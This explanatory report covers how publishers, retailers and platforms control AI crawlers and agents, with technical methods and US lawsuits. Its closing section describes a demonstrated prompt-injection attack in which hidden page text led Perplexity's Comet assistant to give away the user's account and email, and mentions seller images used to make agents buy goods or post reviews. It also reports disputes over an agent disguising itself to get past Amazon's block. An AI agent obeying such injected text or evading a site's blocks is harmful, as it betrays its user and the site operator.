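News publishers have become the strictest site operators. In May 2026 Dow Jones rewrote the robots.txt files of its consumer news sites, including The Wall Street Journal and Barron's, to disallow every bot it has not listed. The Journal's list has more than 60 bots, including search engines' crawlers and three that belong to OpenAI, which has a licence from Dow Jones's parent company, News Corp (Deck, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*). Nolly Evans, Dow Jones's chief development officer, said bots had shifted from helping readers find articles to summarising them or otherwise benefiting from them, and that the new default signals that companies must negotiate. Dow Jones does not object to chatbots as such, and its chief growth officer, Scott Havens, was relaxed about people one day reading the Journal "through OpenAI,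 Anthropic or whatever" (Roush, 2026, *How Dow Jones decides what AI can access*).

Known Agents, which sells bot monitoring, checked 1,000 leading English-language publishers and found that only about 2 percent disallow all bots by default. They include Reuters, Bloomberg Law and The Register, and many of the others belong to News Corp. Reuters says blocking by default has not reduced its traffic and has cut what it spends on serving bots, according to Search Engine Journal's *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*. Reuters earns much of its money by selling news to other organisations, so its experience may not carry over to a newspaper that depends on visits.

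These are still only requests in robots.txt, whereas People Inc., a large magazine publisher, blocks unlisted bots outright. When it replaced its list of refused bots with a list of admitted ones, the number of user agents it blocked rose from about 2,100 to more than 30,000, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*. Most of these probably have nothing to do with AI, since Known Agents tracks only a little over 2,000 AI-related bots. Smaller newsrooms block bots too, including Bay City News in California, which did so after AI bots ignored its request to stay out (Nakashima, 2026, *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign*).

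Surveys of robots.txt show that publishers refuse training crawlers most often, but many also refuse fetchers. IPTC gives the share of about 500 publishers that bar each bot from their whole site:

| Company | Training crawler | Search crawler | User-triggered fetcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 38.1% | 20.0% | 24.8% |
| Anthropic | 37.5% | 19.3% | 18.3% |
| Meta | 30.5% | none listed | 19.3% |
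| Perplexity | none listed | 29.7% | 18.7% |

A quarter of these publishers refuse ChatGPT-User, even though it visits only when someone has asked a question. Just 1.2 percent refuse Microsoft's Bingbot, which sends them readers. About half refuse none of the 63 AI bots that IPTC tracks, and about a quarter refuse more than 20. Lists that long suggest that many operators copy a ready-made list, so a rule against a fetcher does not always reflect a decision about fetchers.

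Other surveys find higher rates among larger titles. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* reports that 34 percent of the 50 biggest news sites refuse all 11 AI bots in the analysis, while 14 percent admit them all. The Telegraph's head of search optimisation said publishers block the bots because there is "almost no value exchange". In Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026*, 51 percent of 100 newspaper sites refuse GPTBot, while 12 percent explicitly admit OAI-SearchBot and 8 percent ChatGPT-User. Zyte, which sells scraping services, also found that 86 percent restrict bots they do not name. That figure probably includes sites that close only a folder or two, because otherwise it would conflict with Known Agents' 2 percent.

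Retailers may gain a sale from an agent, but they worry because the shopper who sends it sees fewer of their own recommendations and advertisements. Amazon sells advertising space in its search results and has its own assistant, so an outside agent competes with both. Shops have also long fought programs that copy their prices or buy up scarce stock, and many block unfamiliar software whatever its purpose.

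de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, measured how often this happens. They visited 555 merchants' sites with two programs that openly named themselves, one a simple bot and the other an automated browser. Neither could read the home page at 105 of the sites, or 19 percent. The share was 8 percent for sports and venue sites, 29 percent for retailers and 43 percent for the 35 travel sites. No shop could have known the researchers' programs in advance, so the results show how merchants treat an honest stranger. ChatGPT's agent might fare better or worse.

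Other businesses want agents as customers. Some adopt new protocols that standardize checkout between an agent and a shop. The agent also has to be able to find the terms. Of 330 online stores that de Valois-Franklin and colleagues assessed, only 18 published enough for an agent to work out the total price. Young software companies, whose websites are meant to be found, are even more welcoming to AI. Mehri and colleagues, whose company sells measurement of visibility in AI answers, read the robots.txt files of 569 startups in October 2026 and found that 82 percent named no AI crawler. Eighteen sites refused a training crawler, five a user-triggered fetcher and three an AI search crawler.

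Community platforms depend on their members' posts and want to choose who may take them. Kelly's *Cloudflare says AI companies have been scraping content without limits* quotes Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, who said in 2025 that anyone crawling a site must "be who they say they are" and that a platform should have a say in "who is taking their content for what". Volunteer projects worry mostly about server load. Wikimedia, for example, asks automated clients to include contact details in their User-Agent strings so that its staff can reach whoever runs a troublesome program.

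### Names and addresses

The simplest block is a User-Agent rule. The server or CDN compares the name in each request with a list and returns an error, usually 403, if it finds a match. Like robots.txt, the rule can treat GPTBot and ChatGPT-User differently, but it works only on programs that send their real names. Admitting only listed bots has the same weakness, because the operator must also admit ordinary browsers and anything that presents itself as one, including an agent in a user's own browser.

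Operators can check a visitor's claimed name against published IP ranges. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity list the addresses that their declared programs use, so an operator can refuse a request under Googlebot's name as an impostor if it comes from outside Google's list. Google also offers a check through the domain name system. The operator looks up the name registered for the address, confirms that it belongs to Google, then confirms that the name leads back to the same address. OpenAI publishes separate ranges for its separate bots, so an operator can also tell its fetcher from its training crawler.

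An operator can infer very little from an address that appears on no list. xAI's fetcher, for example, used thousands of scattered addresses. The operator could block whole data centres, since few people browse from them directly, but would also turn away some readers who use VPNs, which relay a user's traffic through rented servers.

### Signed requests

A signature can prove who sent a request without relying on the sender's IP address. The main scheme is Web Bot Auth, which builds on the IETF's 2024 standard for signing HTTP messages. Only the holder of a private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

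1. **Key.** The company that runs the bot creates the pair, keeps the private key and publishes the public one at a standard address on its own domain.
2. **Signature.** For each request, the bot assembles a short text from the name of the site it is visiting, the address of the company's key directory, the key's identifier and the times when the signature starts and expires. It signs this text with the private key and adds the result to the request.
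3. **Check.** The site, or its CDN, obtains the public key, reassembles the same text from the request it received and tests the signature. If anyone has changed the site's name or the times, the test fails.
4. **Decision.** The operator admits, limits or refuses the company that the key belongs to.

The extra headers look roughly like this, with the key and signature shortened:

```
Signature-Agent: "https://agents.example"
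Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
  created=1796428800;expires=1796429100;
  keyid="k7...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:m9Q...:
```

The "@authority" entry stands for the visited site's name, and the two times are five minutes apart. Someone who copied the headers could therefore use them only on that site and during those five minutes. A visitor that sends the company's User-Agent string without its key fails the check.

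A valid signature identifies the company making a request, but it does not show whether a person asked for the page or what the company will do with the copy, unless the company has a separate key for each purpose and uses each key only for that purpose. A missing signature does not show whether a visitor is a person or a bot, because people's browsers do not sign their requests.

Lee and Becker point out in *Your site, your rules* that a platform such as Cloudflare's own may run software for thousands of developers, and that a site operator may trust the platform without trusting all of its customers. They propose that the platform add a header naming the customer, such as `Forwarded: for="openai"`. The site operator then has to trust the platform to name the customer correctly.

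Signing requests works well for hosted agents, because the company can keep the private key on its own servers. An agent that runs on the user's computer would either need a key stored there, where the user could copy it, or have to ask the company to sign each request. Its developer may also not want to identify it. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity was partly about Perplexity's choice not to identify its agent in the User-Agent string.

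### Behavioural detection

Behavioural detection looks for signs of automation in how a visitor acts. A detection service can check whether a visitor sets up encryption the way its claimed browser normally does. It can also record the speed and order of page requests, whether the visitor loads images, and how it moves the pointer and presses keys. A training crawler that opens thousands of pages in sequence without loading images is easy to recognise, but a fetcher's single request provides much less evidence.

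A browser agent on the user's machine is harder still to identify, because it has the same name and address as the user's own browser and only its movements and timing on the page can reveal it. Researchers have distinguished agents from people this way, as de Valois-Franklin and colleagues note. In daily use, the person and the agent may also take turns in the same window, so one visit can include both human and automated clicks.

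When a detector targets rarer visitors, people make up a larger share of those it flags. Known Agents estimates that bots account for about 34 percent of page views across more than 5,000 randomly chosen sites. At that rate, a detector that catches 95 percent of automated visitors and wrongly flags 1 percent of people would flag 323 of the 340 bot views in every 1,000 and about 7 of the 660 human views. If the operator wanted to catch only browser agents, and they made 10 of every 1,000 visits, the same detector would flag nine or ten agents and about ten people, so about half of the visitors it turned away would be human.

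### Challenge pages and puzzles

A challenge page holds back the content until the visitor's software completes a task. Some challenges ask the visitor to pick out pictures or tick a box. Others run a script that examines the browser, with no action needed from the user. These challenges do not reliably stop browser agents, according to research that de Valois-Franklin and colleagues cite.

Many volunteer projects use proof-of-work puzzles, which make the visitor's computer do a calculation before it can see the page. A well-known free example is Anubis, which the developer Xe Iaso released in 2025 after a crawler overloaded Iaso's server. The site sends the browser a random piece of text. The browser adds a number to the text and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable string of digits. It tries new numbers until the string begins with enough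 zeros. Finding such a number takes many attempts, but the server can check it with one calculation. The browser then receives a pass to open further pages, which lasts a week by default.

Each digit has 16 possible values, so a puzzle that requires four zeros takes 16⁴ = 65,536 attempts on average. Suppose a laptop makes 500,000 attempts a second and an older phone makes 50,000. Suppose a crawler rents processors as fast as the laptop for 5 cents an hour and must solve a new puzzle for every page.

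| Zeros required | One reader, laptop | One reader, older phone | Crawl of a million pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.13 seconds | 1.3 seconds | 36 processor-hours, about $1.80 |
| Five | 2.1 seconds | 21 seconds | 583 processor-hours, about $29 |
| Six | 34 seconds | 5.6 minutes | 9,321 processor-hours, about $466 |

A puzzle that costs a crawler only a few hundred dollars would make a phone user wait more than five minutes, so the cost alone will not deter a large AI company. The crawler pays even less if one pass covers unlimited pages, so operators need to limit how much each pass allows.

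Proof-of-work puzzles still reduce traffic, because programs that don't run scripts, including the fetchers that Chen and colleagues tested, would receive the puzzle instead of the article. A browser agent would solve the puzzle as easily as its user's browser does. The puzzle can therefore block a fetcher retrieving one page for one person and admit an agent that opens fifty pages.

### Cloudflare's defaults

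Most site operators do not build their own tools for managing automated visitors. Cloudflare handles traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, and its default settings apply to those sites unless the operator changes them. By September 2025, 3.8 million domains used its service for adding a no-training preference to robots.txt, according to Cloudflare (2025).

In July 2026 Cloudflare replaced its single switch for AI bots with separate controls for Search, Training and Agent traffic, and made them available to customers on free plans. The Agent category covers user-triggered fetchers, such as ChatGPT-User, and browser agents, such as Gemini or Claude controlling Chrome.

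For domains that joined on or after 15 September, Cloudflare by default blocks Agent traffic on pages with advertisements and allows Search. Lee and Becker reason that an advertisement shows the operator meant a person to see the page. On those pages, the default does not treat a visit on a person's behalf as equivalent to a visit by that person. The reasoning applies better to a fetcher, which shows nobody the advertisement, than to an agent working in a browser while its user watches. The default also allows search crawlers, although Lee and Becker acknowledge that Google's search now answers questions directly on its results page. A site may therefore lose some of the same visits to search, though search crawlers also bring readers.

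The Training control was harder to design because Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and training. Cloudflare's July plan would have shut out those crawlers wherever a customer had blocked training. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, describes the four settings that replaced it in September:

| Training setting | Training-only crawlers, such as GPTBot | Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot |
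|---|---|---|
| Allow | Admitted | Admitted |
| Disallow AI Training | Blocked | Admitted, with a request in robots.txt not to train |
| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on those pages | Blocked on those pages |
| Block | Blocked everywhere | Blocked everywhere, including for search |

An operator who chooses "Block" to keep pages out of AI models also stops the crawlers that Google and Bing use for search. This change is easy to miss because the setting used to leave those crawlers alone. About 17 percent of Cloudflare's sites block training, while fewer than 1 percent block search. Rijo reports that existing training blocks now become a robots.txt rule, so those sites don't disappear from search by accident.

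Under "Disallow AI Training", Cloudflare blocks GPTBot but lets the three search companies copy pages, trusting them not to use the copies for training. Microsoft does not yet honour requests not to train. Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* that domains carrying advertising have disallowed training by default since August. An operator can also combine this setting with "Allow Agents". In an example from Cloudflare's *Say it once*, this lets assistants read a recipe for their users but disallows training on it.

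Cloudflare also keeps a list of verified bots. To qualify, a company must identify its bot honestly and not abuse the access. Cloudflare used to admit verified bots by default, but now admits them only if the site operator allows their category. It still blocks unverified bots by default. A company removed from the list, as Perplexity was in its 2025 dispute with Cloudflare, therefore loses access to a large part of the web.

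### When blocks go wrong

All these tools sometimes obstruct people by mistake. A reader may get a challenge page because their VPN shares an address with a scraper, or may be unable to pass a puzzle because scripts are switched off in their browser. Lee and Becker concede that their identification system may not reach beyond "users who can afford to be identifiable", and that small sources of traffic need privacy.

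Measures against bots are particularly likely to shut out blind and partially sighted readers. People who cannot see a picture puzzle cannot solve it, and the audio versions are often hard to make out. An operator who refuses user-triggered fetchers or data-centre traffic also blocks Google's Read Aloud. Some people with limited movement may come to rely on browser agents to fill in forms, and a rule against agents would shut them out too. Blocks also affect older kinds of reading software. IPTC found that 3.1 percent of publishers bar Google's Feedfetcher.

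Lists of admitted bots are hardest on newcomers. An established search engine is on every publisher's list, but a new search engine or a university researcher with a crawler must ask each publisher separately.

Blocking can harm archives even when it works as intended. More than 340 local news sites in the United States now limit the Internet Archive's access to their stories, according to an analysis quoted by Techdirt. Five of the country's seven largest local news publishers own many of these sites. National and international titles, including The New York Times and The Guardian, had already limited access for fear that AI companies would take their articles from the Archive's copies. IPTC found rules against the Archive's crawler at about a tenth of its publishers. Nieman Lab reported that J. Emory Parker, a data editor at the medical news site Stat, wrote that such blocking "absolutely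 sucks" but is "also rational", because AI scraping breaks the loose social contract that made the Archive possible. The Archive's crawler identifies itself and the publishers have nothing against the Archive, but they block it because its copies are open to everyone, including the training crawlers they have blocked on their own sites.

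## Terms of service, contract and trespass claims

A website operator who fails to block a scraper can still sue. In the United States, operators often accuse scrapers of breaking the site's terms of service, the contract a site offers its visitors, or of trespassing on its servers. Both claims come from state law, and the contract claim can succeed only against someone who agreed to the terms.

### How terms become binding

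The safest way for a website to get that agreement is a "clickwrap", which makes the visitor tick a box marked "I agree". In a "sign-in wrap", a notice beside a button tells visitors that they accept the terms by creating an account. A "browsewrap" is only a link, usually at the foot of the page, to terms that treat any use of the site as acceptance.

Courts usually enforce clickwraps and are much more sceptical of browsewraps. According to Mass Law Blog, a browsewrap needs reasonably conspicuous notice under California law, and small text at the foot of a page may not provide it.

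Reddit relies on a browsewrap in its lawsuit against Anthropic over AI training. Its user agreement tells anyone "accessing or using" the site that "you agree to be bound by these Terms". Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's *Reddit Challenges Anthropic's Scraping to Create Generative AI Models* (2025), recalled having to search the landing page for the link to the terms, which was at the bottom of the third column. Goldman thought a win for Reddit on that basis would "completely blow up online contract formation law", because courts now often reject even sign-in wraps.

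Terms behind an inconspicuous link can still bind a visitor who knows them. In Register.com v. Verio (2004), Verio's software queried a database of domain owners every day, and the terms appeared after each query. A federal appeals court compared Verio to someone who takes an apple from a roadside stand every day and sees the price only on leaving. That person can claim not to know the price on the first day, but not on later days. Goldman suggests that Reddit could make a similar argument if Anthropic's employees saw the terms when they opened Reddit accounts.

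McCarthy adds that federal courts in Indiana, New York and Texas have held businesses to terms without proof that anyone at the company had read them, either because the business was sophisticated or because it published similar terms itself. That reasoning would apply to most AI companies, but no California court has adopted it.

### Two clauses on automated access

Amazon's Conditions of Use license visitors to use the site for personal, non-commercial purposes, but have long excluded "data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools". An agent that opens a product page to buy a kettle is arguably a robot, though it gathers data only incidentally. The licence also excludes "any collection and use of any product listings, descriptions, or prices", which, read literally, covers a shopper who copies prices into a spreadsheet.

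Reddit's user agreement permits crawling that follows the site's robots.txt file, but adds that "scraping the Services without Reddit's prior written consent is prohibited". These terms clearly permit a search engine's crawler if robots.txt allows it, and clearly prohibit bulk copying for AI training without consent. It is less clear whether they permit a fetcher to open one thread to answer a question.

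### Who agrees when software visits

A training crawler has no user, so the contract can bind only the company that runs it. The company can be bound even if no employee read the terms, because California's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets software form a contract for its owner without anyone reviewing what the software did. The harder question is whether the company had notice of the terms. Mass Law Blog notes that bots often request content directly, without displaying the full page that contains the link to the terms. Reddit might argue that its terms were available to Anthropic's bots and that the bots' knowledge counts as Anthropic's, but McCarthy knows of no California precedent for that argument.

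A user-triggered fetcher is in a similar position. The person who asked the question may never learn which sites the fetcher opened, so they can hardly have agreed to those sites' terms. If the AI company has no notice of the terms either, nobody has agreed to them and the site operator has no contract claim.

A browser agent working in a user's account is different because the user accepted the site's terms when opening the account and is still bound by them. The company that supplies the agent does not become a party to that contract just by supplying it. The Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's anti-hacking claim against Perplexity but left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms with users. An agent that relies on its user's permission to open a page is therefore also subject to the user's restrictions.

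### Collecting pages while logged out

Meta v. Bright Data (2024) concerned how far an account holder's promises extend. Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraping services, had accepted Facebook's and Instagram's terms when it opened accounts for purposes such as marketing, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. In December 2022 Meta told it to stop scraping. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Game On! Bright Data Scores Major Victory in Web-Scraping Dispute with Meta* (2024) recounts that Bright Data closed its accounts and ended its contracts with Meta, but that Meta maintained the terms still applied.

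Meta argued that its ban covered scraping without logging in, because anyone who visits Facebook uses its physical machines by sending them a request. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *Major Decision Affects Law of Scraping and Online Data Collection*, the court found that the terms governed "your use" of Meta's products and that logged-out scraping was not such "use". Judge Edward Chen concluded that Bright Data had not breached the terms, either while it had accounts or afterwards. MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Scraping Public Data* reported that he let Meta continue with a separate interference claim.

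The court interpreted one company's contract, and another operator could write a broader one. Reddit's, for example, covers "accessing" as well as "using" the site. But broader wording binds only visitors who have agreed to it, and a link in the page footer may not establish agreement. A training crawler that never logs in is therefore less exposed to contract claims than an agent that orders groceries from its user's account, though the agent is much closer to a person browsing.

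### Contract claims and copyright law

Even a valid contract may be unenforceable if it conflicts with federal copyright law. X Corp., formerly Twitter, sued Bright Data for breaking its terms. X was meanwhile selling its own tools for copying public data from the platform, according to the court's order in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (Northern District of California). Judge William Alsup dismissed the complaint on 9 May 2024, with permission to amend it. He wrote that copying of public data from social media "should generally be governed by the Copyright Act", not by "conflicting, ubiquitous" terms, as Law360's *Data Scraper Prevails In Spat With X Corp., Judge Finds Copyright Preemption* (2024) reported.

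Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption, in two ways here. Section 301 of the Copyright Act expressly removes state-law rights equivalent to those under copyright. Ninth Circuit judges have often declined to apply that section to contracts, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*. Alsup instead used conflict preemption, which removes state rules that obstruct the purposes of a federal law.

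In this case, X's users kept the copyright in their posts and gave X only a non-exclusive licence. Copyright law also allows some copying without permission under the fair use defence, and lets anyone copy bare facts. If X could enforce its ban against everybody, it would control copying that Congress had left to users or to the public. According to Heather Meeker's *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues* (2024), Alsup thought it mattered that X offered everyone the same standard form. Two parties who negotiate a contract can agree on a different balance of rights between themselves, whereas standard terms work more like a general law.

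The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit called this use of conflict preemption groundbreaking, but it is one trial judge's view, and other courts need not follow it. In a November 2024 order in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (Northern District of California), Alsup explained that the earlier complaint had failed for two reasons. X had not alleged that Bright Data entered without authorization and caused damage, and it had not alleged that Bright Data copied anything in which X held a right that copyright law does not preempt. An operator's complaint about server load may therefore survive where a complaint about copying fails.

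### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit's case against Anthropic depends on the same distinction. Google and OpenAI pay Reddit for access to its posts, but Anthropic does not. Reddit sued in a San Francisco state court on 4 June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots kept copying posts after Reddit had asked it to stop and that Anthropic trained Claude on them. Anthropic told Fortune (2025) that it disagreed and would defend itself "vigorously".

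Anthropic moved the case to federal court that July, arguing that Reddit was presenting a copyright claim under other names. "These mere labels do not and cannot change the gravamen of Reddit's suit", Anthropic wrote, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*. The type of claim matters because fair use is a defence to copyright claims but not to contract claims. Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that Reddit wanted to avoid a pure copyright case because such claims are harder to prove. Reddit replied that each of its claims included an element that a copyright claim does not require.

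On 30 March 2026 the federal court sent the case back to state court. Judge Trina Thompson agreed with Anthropic that copyright covers the kind of content at issue, but found an "extra element" in each of the five claims. The table is based on Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* and Crowell & Moring's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* (2026).

| Claim | Reddit's accusation | What went beyond copying |
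|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Anthropic broke the user agreement | Limits on how visitors may enter, and a ban on impairing Reddit's systems |
| Unjust enrichment | Anthropic profited unfairly at Reddit's expense | Bypassing technical safeguards and misrepresenting its compliance |
| Trespass to chattels | Anthropic interfered with Reddit's servers | Much the same conduct |
| Interference with contract | Anthropic disrupted Reddit's agreements with its users | Privacy protections that those agreements gave users |
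| Unfair competition | Anthropic's business practices were unlawful, unfair or fraudulent | Among other things, a public claim to honour robots.txt while ignoring it |

The order decided only which court would hear the case. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that the company moving a case to federal court must justify the move, and that the case goes back if there is any doubt. Thompson wrote that the user agreement bound both companies, but she was relying on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer. Anthropic's lawyer called the contract "an allegation of a bargain".

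A federal court in New York reached a different result in 2026 in Reddit's suit against SerpApi, which sells scraped search results. According to Loeb & Loeb (2026), the court dismissed the unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims as preempted because both were essentially about copying, and bypassing a technical barrier did not change that. Thompson had counted bypassing safeguards as an extra element. The courts may have differed partly because they faced different questions, as the New York court was deciding whether the claims could continue at all.

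That question is now before the state court in San Francisco. Anthropic asked Judge Harold Kahn to reject the claims as preempted even if the facts Reddit alleges are true, and the two sides argued for nearly two hours on 12 August 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Reddit stressed its privacy obligations to users. *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (Miller, 2026) reported that Kahn seemed receptive to this argument but did not indicate how he would rule. The March order remains the latest reported ruling.

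Reddit's best argument is probably the one about privacy. McCarthy thought so when Reddit sued, and expected copyright law to defeat most of the other claims. Reddit makes promises to its users about their posts, and it may be unable to keep them if a company takes the posts outside Reddit's official channels. The injury would then come from the broken promises, not from the copying itself. A newspaper that publishes its own articles could not easily make the same argument.

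### Trespass to chattels

Trespass to chattels is an old legal claim for interfering with someone else's movable property. Operators began applying it to servers in the 1990s. The claim doesn't require an agreement, so an operator can bring it without showing that a scraper accepted terms linked in a page's footer.

Bidder's Edge, the defendant in eBay v. Bidder's Edge (2000), ran a website that combined listings from many auction sites. Its crawler sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day, up to about 1.5 percent of the requests eBay received. When eBay blocked its addresses, Bidder's Edge continued through proxy servers, which relay traffic under other addresses. A federal judge in California ordered it to stop. There was little evidence that the crawler had slowed eBay, but the judge reasoned that it used part of eBay's capacity. He added that if the court allowed this, other companies would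 probably crawl the site too, until eBay's customers suffered.

The California Supreme Court took a narrower view of trespass in Intel v. Hamidi (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent six mass emails criticising the company to thousands of its staff. Intel's computers handled them without difficulty. The court held, four to three, that a trespass claim does not cover a message that "neither damages the recipient computer system nor impairs its functioning". It treated eBay's case as one where crawling threatened real impairment.

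Under Hamidi, trespass is a poor fit for a single visit, because a fetcher that opens one article does no measurable harm to a server, even if the operator has expressly refused it. A large total can also mean little traffic per site. Even Cloudflare's highest estimate for Perplexity's alleged undeclared visitor, spread across tens of thousands of domains, averages at most 600 requests per domain per day, about as many as a browser sends to load eight or nine ordinary desktop pages. Traffic differs widely between sites, though, and an archive that receives far more than the average might have a case.

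Mass crawling fits a trespass claim better, but the operator still has to prove harm. Reddit alleged that Anthropic's bots had reduced its server capacity. McCarthy objected that the complaint gave no figure, so the reduction could have been 20 percent or 0.00002 percent. Reddit cites about 100,000 bot visits. Bidder's Edge sent eBay about that many requests every day, and servers in 2000 were much weaker. A volunteer project whose server crashes under a crawler would have much stronger evidence than Reddit, but probably less money for lawyers.

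The eBay judge's worry that other companies would imitate the defendant could help site operators against fetchers, because many AI companies now use them and their requests add up. But a court would have to hold one company responsible for load that its competitors might cause, and after Hamidi a California court would probably want evidence that the combined load threatened the site.

### Companies that supply the software

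A website operator may prefer to sue the company that made the software rather than the customer using it. Ticketmaster did this in Ticketmaster v. RMG (2007), over software that ticket brokers used to buy seats in bulk. Ticketmaster's terms forbade automated programs, and its home page carried a notice that visitors accepted the terms by continuing.

The court found that Ticketmaster would probably win and ordered RMG to stop. Much of its reasoning rested on copyright. Ticketmaster owned its web pages and licensed people to view them only if they followed the terms. A browser stores a temporary copy of each page it opens, so anyone who opened the pages with forbidden software was copying them without a licence. RMG had made such copies itself and given brokers the means to make more, so it was probably liable for both. RMG later stopped defending the case, and in 2008 the court awarded Ticketmaster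 about $18 million.

The Ninth Circuit weakened this theory in MDY v. Blizzard (2010), which concerned a program that played World of Warcraft for its users. It held that players who ran the program broke their contract with Blizzard, the game's maker, but did not infringe its copyright, because the ban on bots had nothing to do with copying. The court still sent the case back for trial on Blizzard's claim that the program's maker had wrongfully interfered with the players' contracts.

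An operator could bring the same kind of claim against a company that sells a browser agent if the company knows that a site's terms forbid agents and still encourages its customers to use one there. The Ninth Circuit left this open in Amazon's case. It ruled only on anti-hacking law and did not decide whether Perplexity could avoid liability "in other contexts, including tort claims" (quoted in McCarthy).

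Goldman reads that opinion as inviting a close look at what a supplier does after handing over its software. By that test, Perplexity is in a better position than RMG was, because Comet sends requests from the user's computer, while RMG apparently relayed them through its own addresses. A company that runs its agent's browser on its own servers is closer to RMG, because every request comes from a machine it controls.

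### Enforcing terms against users

If the supplier is not liable, the operator can still enforce its terms against the customer. Goldman worries that people would then risk serious liability in ordinary online activity unless they researched every service before visiting it, which hardly anyone does. A person who tells an assistant to reorder coffee from Amazon may be breaking a contract they accepted years earlier, without knowing it had a clause on robots.

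The shop is unlikely to sue over the coffee, since it made a sale and would struggle to prove a loss. It is more likely to close the customer's account, which it can do without going to court. The customer could then lose years of order records and access to digital purchases for using software that its developer advertised for this purpose.

Amazon has clearly objected to Comet, however, and Goldman also asks why the law shouldn't enforce that objection. Website operators need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors, though Goldman expects them to claim more than they need. They could at least display their rule on agents at login or checkout instead of leaving it in the terms of service, but a user whose agent is checking out may not be looking at the screen.

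## Anti-hacking and anti-circumvention law

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, accusing it of violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against unauthorized access to computers, and a similar California law. It did not claim a breach of its terms. Other site operators have sued under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing technical controls on access to copyrighted works. The CFAA and section 1201 can apply even if the visitor never agreed to anything, but both require some kind of barrier, and courts are still deciding which barriers count.

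### What counts as unauthorized access

Congress first passed the CFAA in 1984 to protect government computers and those holding financial or national security data. In 1996 it extended the law to any "protected computer", which now covers almost any machine on the internet. A site operator who sues must show that the defendant intentionally accessed such a computer without authorization or beyond what was authorized, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, courts read its ambiguities in the defendant's favour under the rule of lenity.

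The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in Van Buren v. United States (2021). A police sergeant with valid access to a licence plate database ran a search in exchange for money, against his department's policy. The Court held that he had not broken the CFAA because he was entitled to open those records, whatever his reason. It described authorization as a gate that is either up or down, and warned that a wider reading would criminalize "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". The Court did not settle whether only technical barriers, such as passwords, count as gates or whether contracts and policies can too, as Wu (2026) points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*.

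hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers analyses of their staff. LinkedIn told it to stop and tried to block it. In hiQ v. LinkedIn (2022), the Ninth Circuit concluded that copying such pages is probably not access "without authorization", since anyone can open them without logging in. But according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the trial court later found that hiQ's scraping and its use of fake profiles broke LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000 and a permanent ban.

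Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016) concerned pages behind a login. Power ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks in one place. With its users' permission, it had promotional messages sent to their Facebook friends. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power switched to other addresses. The Ninth Circuit held Power liable for continuing after the letter, because it needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users. The judges compared Power to someone who has a friend's key to a safe deposit box but carries a shotgun into the bank, which can throw that person out despite the friend's permission.

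Power Ventures looked like a good precedent for Amazon because Perplexity's assistant also worked inside password-protected accounts with the users' permission, and Amazon had also told Perplexity to stay out.

### Amazon's case against Comet

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store, and it repeated this after the launch. The main dispute was over identification. Comet's assistant sent the same User-Agent string as Google Chrome, so Amazon could not easily distinguish the assistant from a human shopper. Amazon identified and blocked the assistant at first, and the two companies disagree about whether Perplexity then deliberately changed the string to get past the block.

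In its complaint, reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025), Amazon asked Perplexity to be transparent and to respect Amazon's right to limit what Perplexity's agent does in customers' accounts. It called Perplexity an intruder whose trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick".

The request for disclosure is reasonable on its face, because a shop that cannot tell agents from people cannot investigate an agent's mistakes, limit its speed or offer it a different checkout. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post by a former Mozilla engineer, argues in response that Vivaldi and Brave also present themselves as Chrome much of the time, because many websites wrongly disable features for browsers they don't recognise. That explains why Comet would copy Chrome's string, but not why the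 assistant sent no other signal. Software can send Chrome's string along with a separate signed header that identifies it, as ChatGPT's agent has done. Perplexity more likely sent no such signal because Amazon had said it would block the agent.

Amazon also argued that Comet endangered its customers through prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a page an AI model reads. The model receives the user's request and the page's text together and may follow instructions in either. Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated an attack in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, and hidden text on that page led the assistant to hand over the user's Perplexity account and email from their Gmail. An attacker could also try to make an agent buy goods or post fake reviews on Amazon, using instructions placed on another site or in a seller's product photos on Amazon.

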